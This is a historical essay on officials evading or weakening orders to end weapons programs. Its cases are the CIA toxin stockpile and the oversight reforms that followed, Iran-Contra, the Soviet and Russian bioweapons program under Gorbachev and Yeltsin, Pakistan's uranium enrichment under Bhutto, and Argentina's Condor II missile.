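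Helms called the episode an "aberration" that had happened once to his knowledge, and doubted that anyone could legislate against occasional disobedience. He had worked in the CIA for 25 years and thought it unusually well disciplined. But he had believed for five years that this toxin was gone, so his not knowing of other cases is weak evidence that there were none. Mondale had the opposite impression. He said that in its inquiries, including its closed investigation of assassination plots, the committee kept getting records in which "something happened and nobody did it".

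Church had speculated in 1975 that the CIA might have behaved like a "rogue elephant". The House investigation, led by Representative Otis Pike, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict him. The Pike Committee found that the agency had been "utterly responsive" to the president and his national security adviser, not out of control. The House voted in January 1976 not to release the committee's report, but the *Village Voice* published much of it the following month. In its final report, in April 1976, Church's committee came closer to Pike's position and said that the CIA was not, in broad terms, out of control.

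The final report discussed the toxin only in a short passage, which said that a CIA scientist had acquired it despite instructions to relinquish the material that the Army held for the agency. The committee therefore sided with Gordon's superiors on the point he had contested under oath. Its general conclusion focused less on individuals. The U.S. Senate Historical Office quotes the committee's finding that abuses had occurred "primarily because checks and balances" meant to ensure accountability "have not been applied".

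Pike's finding and the toxin case are compatible. His committee drew its conclusion largely from covert operations that presidents had wanted. When a president orders an operation, he asks how it is going, and an agency that did nothing would soon have to explain itself. But after ordering a weapon destroyed, he expects to hear nothing more about it, so the agency's silence doesn't tell him whether it obeyed. An agency can therefore be highly responsive to orders to act and still be unreliable about orders to stop. Helms told the committee that many presidential orders arrived every week and that this one had not seemed especially important.

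### Why vague orders suit both sides

Senator Robert Morgan suspected that plausible denial had contributed to the confusion. The idea dates from the CIA's first years, when a 1948 National Security Council directive required the government to plan covert operations so that it could plausibly disclaim responsibility if they were exposed. Colby told the Church Committee that he had rejected the doctrine. He described it as a way of dealing with foreign governments and said it was never meant to keep the American government ignorant of its own activities, but he accepted that it could have that effect. In its 1975 report on assassination plots, the committee concluded that officials had stretched the doctrine to hide the decisions of presidents and their senior staff.

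An oral order in general terms benefits both the leader, who can later deny that he meant what was done, and the subordinate, who has room to interpret it and can say afterward that he believed he had authority. If the order is not carried out, the superior can say that he gave it, the subordinate can say that he never heard it, and an investigator cannot prove either of them wrong. Karamessines and Gordon were in roughly this position in September 1975. Karamessines also testified that nobody had mentioned shellfish toxin to him by name and that the discussion had been about "dangerous chemicals". Helms said that as a layman he would not have known how to write a directive covering everything Gordon had described, and that a scientist would probably have drawn the boundary differently.

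The CIA had adopted oral orders to protect operations that the government might need to disown, but its officials also used them for the order to destroy the toxin, which did not need to be secret. Nixon had announced the policy to the world and wanted credit for it, so a written instruction could not have embarrassed him. Senator Walter Huddleston told Helms that written orders would have been useful proof if a foreign government had ever questioned American sincerity. Helms agreed, though he also said that a secret organization that had to put everything in writing would come to "a resounding halt".

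### What each reform would have caught

Congress had begun to change the oversight rules before investigators found the toxin. A December 1974 law barred the CIA from spending money on covert operations abroad unless the president found them important to national security and reported them to the appropriate congressional committees, of which Colby counted six. The law would not have applied to the toxin, because nobody was using it in an operation.

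In February 1976, President Gerald Ford issued Executive Order 11905, which is best known for banning political assassination. The order also set up an Intelligence Oversight Board of three people from outside the government and told the agencies' inspectors general and general counsels to report to the board any activities that raised questions of legality or propriety. This gave the president a source of information that bypassed the CIA's director. Such a board would not have helped in 1970, because Helms's inspector general did not know about the freezer.

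The permanent committees gave Congress staff who could follow a subject for years. The Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence in May 1976, and the House created its own in 1977. Mathias had told Colby that some members of Congress used to recoil from knowing what the CIA did, which Mathias considered a dereliction of duty. A standing committee with its own files might have asked the agency in 1970 how it was carrying out a well-publicized presidential order. Helms would probably have replied in good faith that the toxins were gone, and only a request for proof would have exposed the error.

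The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 required the heads of intelligence agencies to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed" and to report illegal activities and significant failures. An agency head who has been told that an order was carried out cannot report that it was defied until someone tells him.

In 1989 Congress gave the CIA an inspector general appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, where earlier ones had served at the director's pleasure. The new inspector general had a legal right of access to the agency's records and employees, and a director who blocked an investigation on national security grounds had to explain why to the intelligence committees within seven days. Of all the reforms, this one would have had the best chance of finding the toxin, because the inspector general can open a vault and count what is in it without waiting for a complaint.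 It is still no guarantee, since the inspector general in 1963 had learned of the program and written about it, and 12 years later officers were still able to persuade an investigator that the 1963 report overstated the matter.

The 1991 oversight act requires a president to approve covert action in writing, forbids retroactive approval, and covers any part of the government that carries out the action. It addresses vague oral orders, but only when a president is authorizing something. It does not require an agency to certify that it has ended a program or destroyed a stockpile.

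### Iran-Contra as a test

Congress passed the 1991 act and created the statutory inspector general largely because the earlier reforms had failed in the Iran-Contra affair. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, partly to free American hostages in Lebanon. Staff of the National Security Council, chiefly Oliver North, diverted some of the profits to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The Boland Amendment of October 1984 had barred agencies involved in intelligence from spending money to support the Contras' war.

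The new committees did not discover any of this themselves. In August 1986 members of the House intelligence committee questioned North about press reports that he was helping the Contras. They asked roughly the right question but accepted his false answers, as Helms had accepted Gottlieb's reply. In October Nicaraguan forces shot down a supply plane and captured an American crew member, and in November a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales.

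President Reagan approved the arms sales, so nobody defied him by making them. In December 1985 he signed a finding to cover a shipment the CIA had already assisted. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed that finding. In January 1986 Reagan signed another, which directed officials not to tell Congress. He also wanted his staff to keep the Contras going while Congress withheld the money. In most of the affair, therefore, officials defied Congress while doing what the president wanted, or what they thought he wanted.

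The diversion of money is harder to classify. Poindexter testified that he approved it and deliberately did not tell Reagan, so that the president could deny it. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel in the affair, found no credible evidence that Reagan had known. Poindexter broke no presidential order, because Reagan had never forbidden the diversion, and he said he was confident that Reagan would have approved. This was a nearly pure case of plausible deniability, since a subordinate decided what the president would prefer not to know.

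Iran-Contra tested the reforms in a case where the White House itself was hiding something. The 1980 act depended on the executive branch to inform the committees, and Reagan chose not to. An agency that hides a weapon from the president is in a weaker position, because the president and the committees both have reason to look for it and can share what they learn. But the affair suggests that an overseer who relies on officials' answers can fail whether the White House or an agency is hiding something.

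### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Colby received the 1975 tip because he had asked for it. A 1998 law gave intelligence employees a formal route to Congress that does not depend on a sympathetic director. An employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. Later measures, including a 2014 statute, prohibited reprisals against employees who use such channels.

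The head of the agency can hold up a complaint made through this route. In 2019, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged a complaint about President Donald Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress past the seven-day limit. He released it after the dispute became public. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

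In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful, but she declined to reinstate the officials who had sued because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

If an agency is deceiving the president, an inspector he can dismiss may still serve him well, because both want the same information. The risk that weapons stay hidden is greater when a complaint would embarrass the president, or when he would rather not learn whether his order was obeyed. An employee who knows about a forbidden stockpile cannot easily tell which kind of president he is dealing with. If he has seen inspectors lose their jobs, he may reasonably decide to say nothing.

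## Orders weakened by the officials who carry them out: Soviet and Russian biological weapons

In Moscow in 1990, officials of the Soviet biological weapons program drafted their own order to stop, whereas Nathan Gordon had no part in writing the order he failed to carry out. According to one of the Soviet officials, the decree came back from the Kremlin with an added paragraph requiring them to stay ready to start again.

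For most of its history, the Soviet biological weapons program involved no defiance of orders. According to Leitenberg (2014), in a statement to the US Congress titled *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, and the work violated the Biological Weapons Convention from 1975. The scientists and officers who deceived foreign governments were carrying out policy. Defiance became possible only near the end, when Mikhail Gorbachev and then Boris Yeltsin moved to cut the program back or close it.

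### Who ran the program

Biopreparat, founded in 1973, was an ostensibly civilian agency that made vaccines and antibiotics and also ran the large civilian side of the weapons program. According to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), it had about 40 facilities in 15 cities in 1990, and about a dozen of the facilities did only weapons work. Ken Alibek, the agency's former first deputy chief, wrote the memoir with a journalist after leaving for the United States in 1992.

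Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Biopreparat secretly reported to the 15th Directorate, which the General Staff had created to direct the expanded program. The Defense Ministry had its own institutes, which Zilinskas places at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk. Above them all, the Military Industrial Commission (VPK in Russian) coordinated weapons production across the economy. Its last five-year plan for Biopreparat listed nearly 300 projects.

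The program relied more on the ability to make weapons quickly than on stored weapons. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight reserve plants that together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. A leader could therefore have destroyed every filled bomb and still left much of the program's military value intact.

Most Biopreparat employees knew little of its purpose. At Vector, its virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared for the offensive work. Others were told that the institute did civilian research or, if they had a somewhat higher clearance, that it studied defenses against germ weapons. Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the Convention. *Pravda* reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print its first two articles, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy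 their stocks.

People who did know the purpose could justify the work by supposing that the Americans had secretly kept their own program. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged that belief. Even after Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing offensive work. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, more than a year after Nixon's announcement, and it ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the operation had not affected the decision to violate the treaty.

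### The stockpile and the defector

By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing biological weapons, under the label "Special Problems", because a future chemical weapons treaty might bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. Its members considered destroying the stockpile and keeping the rest of the program, which suggests they wanted inspectors to find no weapons but still wanted to be able to make more. They set an 18-month timetable, but the Defense Ministry and Biopreparat repeatedly pressed for extensions, and Leitenberg believes destruction began only in late 1989. The officials delayed, apparently with the Politburo's consent, but did not openly refuse.

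In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described the size of the organization and its work on genetically engineered pathogens. American and British intelligence had suspected an offensive program for years, but Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, credits Pasechnik with making the evidence credible enough for presidents and prime ministers to act on. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, took part in the later visits to Soviet sites and found that they confirmed Pasechnik's account of the places the inspectors saw. Pasechnik knew less about the Kremlin. The Spectator (1993) reported his belief that many high officials must have known Biopreparat's real purpose, but he inferred this from how the Soviet system worked.

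The defection set off an argument inside the Soviet government. On January 5, 1990, the Foreign Ministry sent a draft resolution to 15 people. It proposed telling the West that Moscow was investigating a 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory, and exchanging some information with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defense minister, objected that this would contradict all the earlier Soviet denials. Within a week a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, had withdrawn the wording. Two Central Committee staff members complained that he had had "no right to disclose" the subject to the 15 recipients, even though his ministry had to answer for the program abroad. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains translations of the correspondence, which comes from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, one of the two staff members. It was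 published through the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington.

### The fifth paragraph

Alibek's memoir contains the main evidence that officials weakened an order to stop. He recalls proposing in the spring of 1990 that Biopreparat ask Gorbachev to end all offensive research and production. He argued that this would help the agency survive, because Pasechnik had exposed it to American pressure and it could hope for pharmaceutical and defensive work if it gave up the rest. The head of Biopreparat, General Yury Kalinin, was angry at first but agreed to look at a draft. Kalinin also had a use for a decree, because he wanted to free Biopreparat from the Ministry of Medical Industry.

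Alibek and a colleague drafted a decree of four paragraphs. The first would end Biopreparat's role as an offensive warfare agency, and the last would separate it from the ministry. Kalinin questioned every word, then telephoned Gorbachev's office daily for weeks. On May 5, 1990, he showed Alibek the finished decree. It contained all four paragraphs and a fifth, which instructed Biopreparat "to keep all of its facilities prepared for further manufacture and development".

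Alibek suspected that Colonel Vladimir Davydov, a senior official at Biopreparat, had added the paragraph, and asked him whether he had. Davydov did not answer. Kalinin told Alibek not to take the matter so seriously, because with this paper "everyone gets to do what he wants to do". Alibek had grounds for suspicion but did not know who was responsible. Somebody at the VPK or on Gorbachev's staff could have written the paragraph. Gorbachev may even have wanted it, since the Politburo had considered much the same policy in 1986.

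Officials acted on whichever part of the decree they preferred. Alibek ordered the plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to destroy a chamber for testing explosive dispersal. The plant's director asked whether Alibek had been drinking, and began work only after Alibek threatened to fire him. Vector converted some large buildings to civilian use, but its director had heard about the fifth paragraph and went ahead with a new building for growing dangerous viruses. Davydov authorized railcars to carry mobile production plants. Headquarters never sent the decree to the institute directors, who knew it existed but could not act on it without instructions.

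Even the original four paragraphs would not have applied to the Defense Ministry's own institutes. When Alibek told General Valentin Yevstigneyev, the new head of the 15th Directorate, about the plan, Yevstigneyev called it stupid and asked to be left out. Funding was also a reason to continue the program. A general at the state planning agency told Alibek that he had 300 million rubles for Biopreparat in the 1990 budget, and he dismissed suggestions that the money go to civilian medicine.

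Like many American executive orders, the decree was largely written by the agency it governed. Kalinin, the agency's head, wanted independence from the ministry, and the decree gave it to him in return for a promise to stop offensive work. The fifth paragraph canceled much of that promise.

### How far to trust Alibek

The decree is not among the eight documents that Hoffman published, so Alibek's memory is the source for its wording. One of the eight gives his story limited support. *Biological weapons*, as it is now titled, contains the talking points that officials in Moscow prepared for Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze's meeting with the US secretary of state, James Baker, on August 1, 1990. It claims that the political leadership had examined Soviet compliance, taken "special decisions" and instructed the authorities to comply rigorously. That could describe a decree like the one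 Alibek remembered. But the officials were writing to mislead Baker. Both the final points and the draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), include the sentence "We have no biological weapons", and officials willing to write that could also have invented the decisions.

The inspectors' findings are better evidence that the capacity survived. In January 1991, eight months after the decree, a joint American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes. At Obolensk, their hosts refused to let them into the aerosol test chambers and the plague laboratories, on quarantine grounds that Kelly calls spurious. At Vector, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. One would expect this from an agency that was preserving its facilities, but also from one that had never been ordered to stop, so the visits cannot confirm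 the fifth paragraph.

Alibek's memoir and Kelly's account name the same four sites, which suggests that Alibek was as close to the arrangements as he claimed. The memoir is less reliable on other points. Alibek wrote that Biopreparat had already removed all evidence of weapons research from Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, but Kelly's team found test chambers there, which officials described as agricultural equipment, and milling machines that they said were for grinding salt. Alibek also described planning to load anthrax onto SS-18 intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead for such missiles.

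Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to keep track of decisions at the highest level. Alibek is therefore a more reliable source on what Kalinin and Davydov did with the decree than on what Gorbachev meant by it.

### What Gorbachev knew

On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest, telling Soviet officials that they had information about a large, secret biological weapons program. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March, but Hoffman's date of May 14 is more reliable because he published detailed notes by Alexander Bessmertnykh, the deputy to Shevardnadze who received the ambassadors. The difference matters for Alibek's story because the decree of May 5 could have been a response to a protest in March. If the protest came on May 14, officials were already trying to limit the damage from Pasechnik's defection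 before any government complained.

Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, wrote to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze about the program the day after the protest, at Gorbachev's request. According to Zaikov, the Defense Ministry had developed 12 formulas for biological weapons, and the means of using them, by 1985. He also claimed that the Americans were doing similar work. Hoffman calls the letter very selective and concludes from it that Soviet officials lied to each other, "including the president of the country".

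It is uncertain how much Gorbachev had known earlier. Hoffman says only that the letter proves he had some details by May 15. Leitenberg says Politburo documents show "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive program while he was denying it to foreign leaders. Leitenberg also says military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev. Leitenberg's two claims are compatible, because a leader can know that a program exists and still be misled about its size.

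If Alibek is right, Gorbachev approved an order to end Biopreparat's offensive work ten days before Zaikov wrote. That would be evidence that he already knew about the work, unless he signed the order without reading it. Kalinin's contact in the president's office had complained that dozens of papers arrived every day and that he didn't know how to get Gorbachev to look at this one.

By May 15 at the latest, Gorbachev had enough information to know that a flat denial would be false, but he kept denying the program. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or their senior officials pressed him or Shevardnadze to close it. Gorbachev was politically weak in those months. The Warsaw Pact was breaking up, Soviet cities were short of food, and he had come to depend on hard-liners, whom he would have antagonized by attacking the military's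 secrets.

Gorbachev's case is therefore not a clear example of defiance. The only order known to have ended offensive work covered a single agency and came with permission to keep the factories ready. Although his officials misled him about details of the program, he helped them hide its existence from other governments.

He did agree to foreign visits, and Shevardnadze had offered Baker access to any site on the American list. But Alibek says the Foreign Ministry left the choice of sites to the program's own officials, and Yevstigneyev told him that "no foreigner is getting into our military sites". The long negotiations over rules for the visits also gave Biopreparat time to clean its laboratories and prepare cover stories.

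### Yeltsin's decree and the men who enforced it

Yeltsin gave a much clearer order. Soon after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, he publicly acknowledged the offensive program, under American pressure, and privately told the American and British governments that Soviet officials had lied to them. He promised to abolish the program and dismiss the officers who had run it. On April 11, 1992, he issued a decree that ended the program and committed Russia to the Convention. Two weeks later, Viktor Litovkin responded in *Izvestiya* with an article that *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, a catalogue of documents, lists under a title ending "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived".

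Yeltsin left enforcement largely to people from the old weapons establishment. In February he had set up a commission under General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who had opposed destroying Russia's chemical weapons. Oleg Ignatiev, who had worked on biological weapons at the VPK since the early 1980s, also joined the commission. Yevstigneyev and Kalinin, who had advised Yeltsin in January to continue the program, kept their jobs, according to Leitenberg.

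Yeltsin had more reason than Helms to distrust his subordinates' assurances. He knew that these officials had deceived foreign governments, and some had told him directly that they disagreed with the policy. He may have kept them because few other Russians understood the program well enough to dismantle it. He could still have sent his own inspectors, whose careers did not depend on the program.

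Yeltsin made one attempt at this. In August 1992, after another defector reported continuing violations, the British and American governments protested about the institute in Leningrad, by then renamed St. Petersburg. Yeltsin ordered an inquiry, and a commission of senior Russian academics met at the institute in November. Kelly recalls that American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators and officials from Biopreparat and the Defense Ministry watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work. The foreign observers left frustrated by the work that was still going on and by the superficial inquiry.

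### The Trilateral process

The August protest also led Russia, Britain and the United States to issue an agreement known as the Trilateral Statement on September 14, 1992. Russia declared that it had ceased offensive research, dismantled production lines, closed test facilities and dissolved the Defense Ministry department responsible for the program. It agreed to admit visitors to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to protection for commercial secrets. Leitenberg and Zilinskas both say that Russia also promised access to the military sites. The three governments still had to negotiate the procedures for such visits, and most of the argument over the next three years was about those procedures.

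The teams visited four sites in Russia under the agreement, Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993 and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. Three of the sites shared ground or had links with other suspect organizations. The hosts insisted on a legal definition of each site, so the teams could enter a neighboring building only if they gave up a visit elsewhere. Even so, at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the teams found signs of weapons work after 1975, including aerosol test chambers, large-scale production equipment in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines.

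Including the 1991 visits, foreign inspectors saw seven different sites. Leitenberg estimates that the whole program had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, so the inspectors saw about one in six or seven. They saw none of the three main military institutes.

Russia had demanded equal access in return. In 1994 Russian teams visited two Pfizer plants, a government animal disease laboratory and a British company that had packaged anthrax vaccine. Pfizer was worried about its commercial secrets and cooperated only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Equal access suited Russian officials who wanted to slow the process, because Moscow could now answer each new Western demand with a matching one. At talks in 1994 they sought detailed rules that would limit visits to two days and exclude parts of a location. They also asked for access to American and British facilities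 in other countries.

Leitenberg says that Russian negotiators caused the talks to break down between 1993 and 1996. Kelly blames all three sides for "a lack of collective resolve". He writes that the process ended in April 1996, when Russia's foreign minister sent the US secretary of state a letter that went unanswered. By then Western governments had other business with Moscow that looked more likely to succeed.

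The process produced some results. Staff at Obolensk destroyed or dismantled some facilities and equipment, and Berdsk and Omutninsk changed at least part of their work, though Kelly is unsure how much of this the visits caused. The United States and the European Union later paid to convert Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry facilities to civilian work, which also gave them access to the facilities and assurance about what the staff were doing. The military institutes had no such arrangement and were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2014 and 2016.

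### Disobedience, neglect or policy

Zilinskas believes the military disobeyed Yeltsin. He writes that Yeltsin tried to close the program, but the Defense Ministry undermined him by keeping its biological institutes running and their work secret. American compliance reports up to 1995 similarly described Yeltsin as wanting to end the program but facing resistance. Yeltsin complained that officials were stonewalling his deputies and that he could not find out what was happening. The best evidence of disobedience comes from September 1992, when the American and British governments said that the program was still going on. If their intelligence was right, someone was violating the decree Yeltsin had issued in April.

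Leitenberg places more of the blame on Yeltsin, whom he calls inept, unconcerned and "essentially oblivious". Yeltsin apparently thought that a decree would be enough, and he gave up on the issue despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton. The two scholars wrote a history of the program together and share much of their evidence, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their differences are mainly in emphasis. Keeping resistant officials in place encourages further resistance, and those officials can safely wait once they see that the president has lost interest.

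Outsiders cannot tell whether offensive work continued at the military institutes. Russia's refusal to admit visitors is weak evidence of a weapons program, since armed forces keep visitors out of many places for ordinary reasons. Kelly says only that the military part of the Soviet program "still remains concealed". The record does support the conclusion that the Defense Ministry obstructed the access Yeltsin's government had promised, and that Yeltsin did not force it to comply.

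Defiance has been a poor explanation for the secrecy since 1999. According to Zilinskas, after Vladimir Putin became acting president that year, the government reversed Yeltsin's admission and took the official position that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research. An institute that stays closed to outsiders is therefore acting in line with what the president says in public.

Some of Putin's statements suggest more than secrecy. In an essay of February 2012, while he was prime minister, he listed "genetic" weapons among those that countries would develop in the more distant future. After he won the presidency the next month, his defense minister publicly promised to carry out the tasks in the essay, including developing weapons based on new physical principles. That promise makes the passage harder to read as only a forecast. Leitenberg and Zilinskas both point out that genetic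 weapons would almost certainly violate the Convention, but neither claims to know whether anyone has built one.

In 1992 military officials probably resisted their president, who did little to overcome their resistance. Under Putin, any violation is more likely to be state policy than defiance by officials.

### Present accusations

The US State Department has found that Russia is failing to comply with the Convention. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the department reached the same finding on China and North Korea in a report that followed the 2020 poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Such reports rely on intelligence that readers cannot check. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized an edition from Donald Trump's first term for offering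 little evidence.

Lieutenant General Alexey Rtishchev, who commands Russia's radiation, chemical and biological protection troops, made a counter-accusation in June 2026, claiming that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine had worked on components of biological weapons. *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes his argument that the laboratories kept pathogens that did not match Ukraine's current health problems. He named cholera, tularemia and brucellosis. This is thin evidence, because laboratories also need such organisms for diagnosis and vaccines, and the Convention allows protective research.

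Rtishchev cited documents that the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had released that month about American funding of foreign laboratories. She identified about 40 in Ukraine that studied pathogens, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*. Funding such research does not show that anyone was making weapons. Kommersant adds that the United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no information about violations by Ukraine or the United States, and that in November 2022 the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov still says neither country has answered Russia's questions.

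In October 2026 American officials were asking about the death of a worker from a plague research center in Siberia. They told Moscow that its failure to disclose details ran counter to its international health obligations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). The complaint concerns the risk of an outbreak, and the death is not evidence of weapons work.

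## Leaders without control of the weapons program: Pakistan and Argentina

Gorbachev and Yeltsin could dismiss the officials who ran their weapons programs, though they rarely did. Benazir Bhutto, who became prime minister of Pakistan in December 1988, lacked that power because the president and the army chief controlled the nuclear program, and the president could dismiss her. Carlos Menem, who became president of Argentina in July 1989, had far more authority over his air force, but he still needed about four years to take a ballistic missile away from it.

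No treaty forbade Pakistan's nuclear weapon or Argentina's missile. Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which is an arrangement among governments to limit missile exports, only in 1993. The only restraint in each country was a policy its leader had adopted under American pressure.

### What Bhutto could find out

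Bhutto gave up some control of the nuclear program before she took office. According to a CIA document of November 22, 1988, described in *The News International* article *Benazir courted generals in 1988 reveal CIA documents*, she had told American officials that she had promised the generals not to touch the army's budget, challenge its policy on Afghanistan or slow the program. She distrusted Ghulam Ishaq Khan, then the acting president, but would support his election if the army insisted.

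Ishaq Khan became president, and the constitution let him appoint the army chief and dismiss the government. He had helped supervise the uranium enrichment project since the 1970s and knew it far better than Bhutto did. By Bhutto's later account, the army chief, General Aslam Beg, referred her questions about the program to Ishaq Khan, who told her that she did not need to know. But Beg has said that she took part in decisions about the program, including one to restrain enrichment. Both had reasons to slant their accounts, since Bhutto wanted Washington to trust her and Beg wanted to show that the army had respected an elected government.

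When Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto visited Washington in June 1989, CIA director William Webster briefed her on Pakistan's nuclear program. One of her American advisers later said that Webster gave her more detail than Pakistan's military ever had. During the same visit, she told Congress that Pakistan neither possessed a nuclear device nor intended to make one.

Bhutto also assured the Americans that Pakistan would not produce weapons-grade uranium. In practice this meant keeping a promise by her predecessor, the military ruler Zia ul-Haq, to enrich uranium to no more than 5% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, most power reactors use up to 5%, and bombs generally use about 90%.

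The limit was easy to reverse. Under ordinary assumptions about waste, enriching natural uranium to 5% takes about 70% of the work of enriching it to 90%. Operators with a stock of 5% material could therefore produce weapons-grade uranium fairly quickly once ordered to. A prime minister without her own inspectors would have had no way to detect the change.

### Whether enrichment resumed without her

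American officials concluded that Pakistan resumed making weapons-grade uranium in the spring of 1990, during a crisis with India over Kashmir. Ishaq Khan dismissed Bhutto on August 6. In a 1992 television interview, she said her own officials had not told her about the restart and that she had learned of it from the American ambassador. She suspected that somebody had restarted the work to justify removing her, but admitted she had no proof.

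The Pakistani newspaper Dawn gives a very different account. According to its *A leaf from history*, Bhutto made sure that officials prepared documents showing that Pakistan had capped the program, "although enrichment continued unabated". If this is right, she was deceiving the United States, nobody was defying her, and enrichment could not have resumed in 1990 because it had never stopped.

A 1985 law made aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush did so every year until October 1990, when, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), Bush concluded that Pakistan had developed a bomb. Because the certifications concerned only possession of a device, they do not prove that enrichment had stayed below 5%.

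Bush may also have changed his position partly because Washington had less reason to be lenient with Pakistan by 1990, after the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. Pakistan had been the route for American aid to the rebels fighting those troops. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* explains that senior Reagan officials obscured Pakistan's nuclear activities to keep that aid flowing, even while writing to each other about lies and broken assurances.

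Bhutto's public statements are weak evidence too. During her second term, in the mid-1990s, her predecessor Nawaz Sharif announced that Pakistan had the bomb. She vigorously denied it, according to MEED's *Pakistan Bhutto rejects nuclear bomb claim*, although Bush had concluded years earlier that Pakistan had one. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary and weapons designer, has written that Pakistan built its first working weapon while Bhutto was in power, but Dawn points out that he does not say in which term. *Pakistan Nuclear Chronology* (2011), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonproliferation group, warns that public sources on classified programs often conflict.

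Bhutto certainly knew after Webster's briefing that the program was meant to produce a weapon. She probably could not check what the enrichment plant was doing, because everyone who could have told her answered to the president or the army. Her claim that enrichment resumed without her consent is plausible, but the main evidence for it is her own word. American intelligence could establish roughly when the plant changed its work, but not who in Islamabad had agreed to the change.

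Even if she is right, this is an imperfect case of defiance. She made a promise to Washington, but it is not clear that she ever ordered the people running the plant to carry it out. In her best-documented instruction to the generals, in November 1988, she said that she would leave the program alone.

### A missile that kept dying

Argentina's air force developed the Condor II after the country lost the 1982 Falklands War with Britain. The CIA expected the missile to carry about 500 kilograms for 750 to 1,000 kilometers. Egypt and Iraq supplied most of the money, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Missile Programs*. Raúl Alfonsín, the civilian president before Menem, set out a space plan in a secret decree, but *El proyecto del misil Cóndor II y la política espacial argentina* (Blinder, 2022) concludes that in practice the air force ran the project, mainly as a ballistic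 missile.

Menem at first defended the missile project. After Bush urged him in September 1989 to suspend it, Menem told reporters in Washington that Argentina would continue the work for peaceful purposes. NTI's chronology of Argentine missiles (2010) quotes an American military report from that December. According to the report, Menem had ordered the project dropped in October, but there were many signs in the next two months that "the missile was anything but dropped". Brigadier General José Juliá, the air force chief, had announced in October that the work would go on.

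Juliá may have been defying a private order or repeating what the president had just told the press. Menem may also have had reasons to delay. A former campaign treasurer alleged that Menem's 1988 campaign took money in return for promising the missile to Libya, and Domingo Cavallo, Menem's first foreign minister, repeated the charge in a memoir. The allegation is unproven, but it makes the events of 1989 a less certain example of defiance than later events.

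The government announced the end of the project several times. In April 1990 the defense minister said it was "frozen" for political reasons and lack of money. The next month Juliá told Reginald Bartholomew, a State Department official, that the project had died. Bartholomew replied that it "has died many times, but still it continues dying".

In July 1990 Menem signed a secret decree that canceled the missile contracts and moved the program to the National Space Research Commission. This did little to reduce the air force's control, because the commission's president was an air force commodore. Two weeks later Iraq invaded Kuwait, which made an Iraqi-funded missile project much more embarrassing. On October 1 Menem told Bush that the Condor was "completely deactivated". By November, according to a CIA report that FAS summarizes, he had officially ended the program and prohibited anyone from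 moving its production equipment, despite protests from air force officers.

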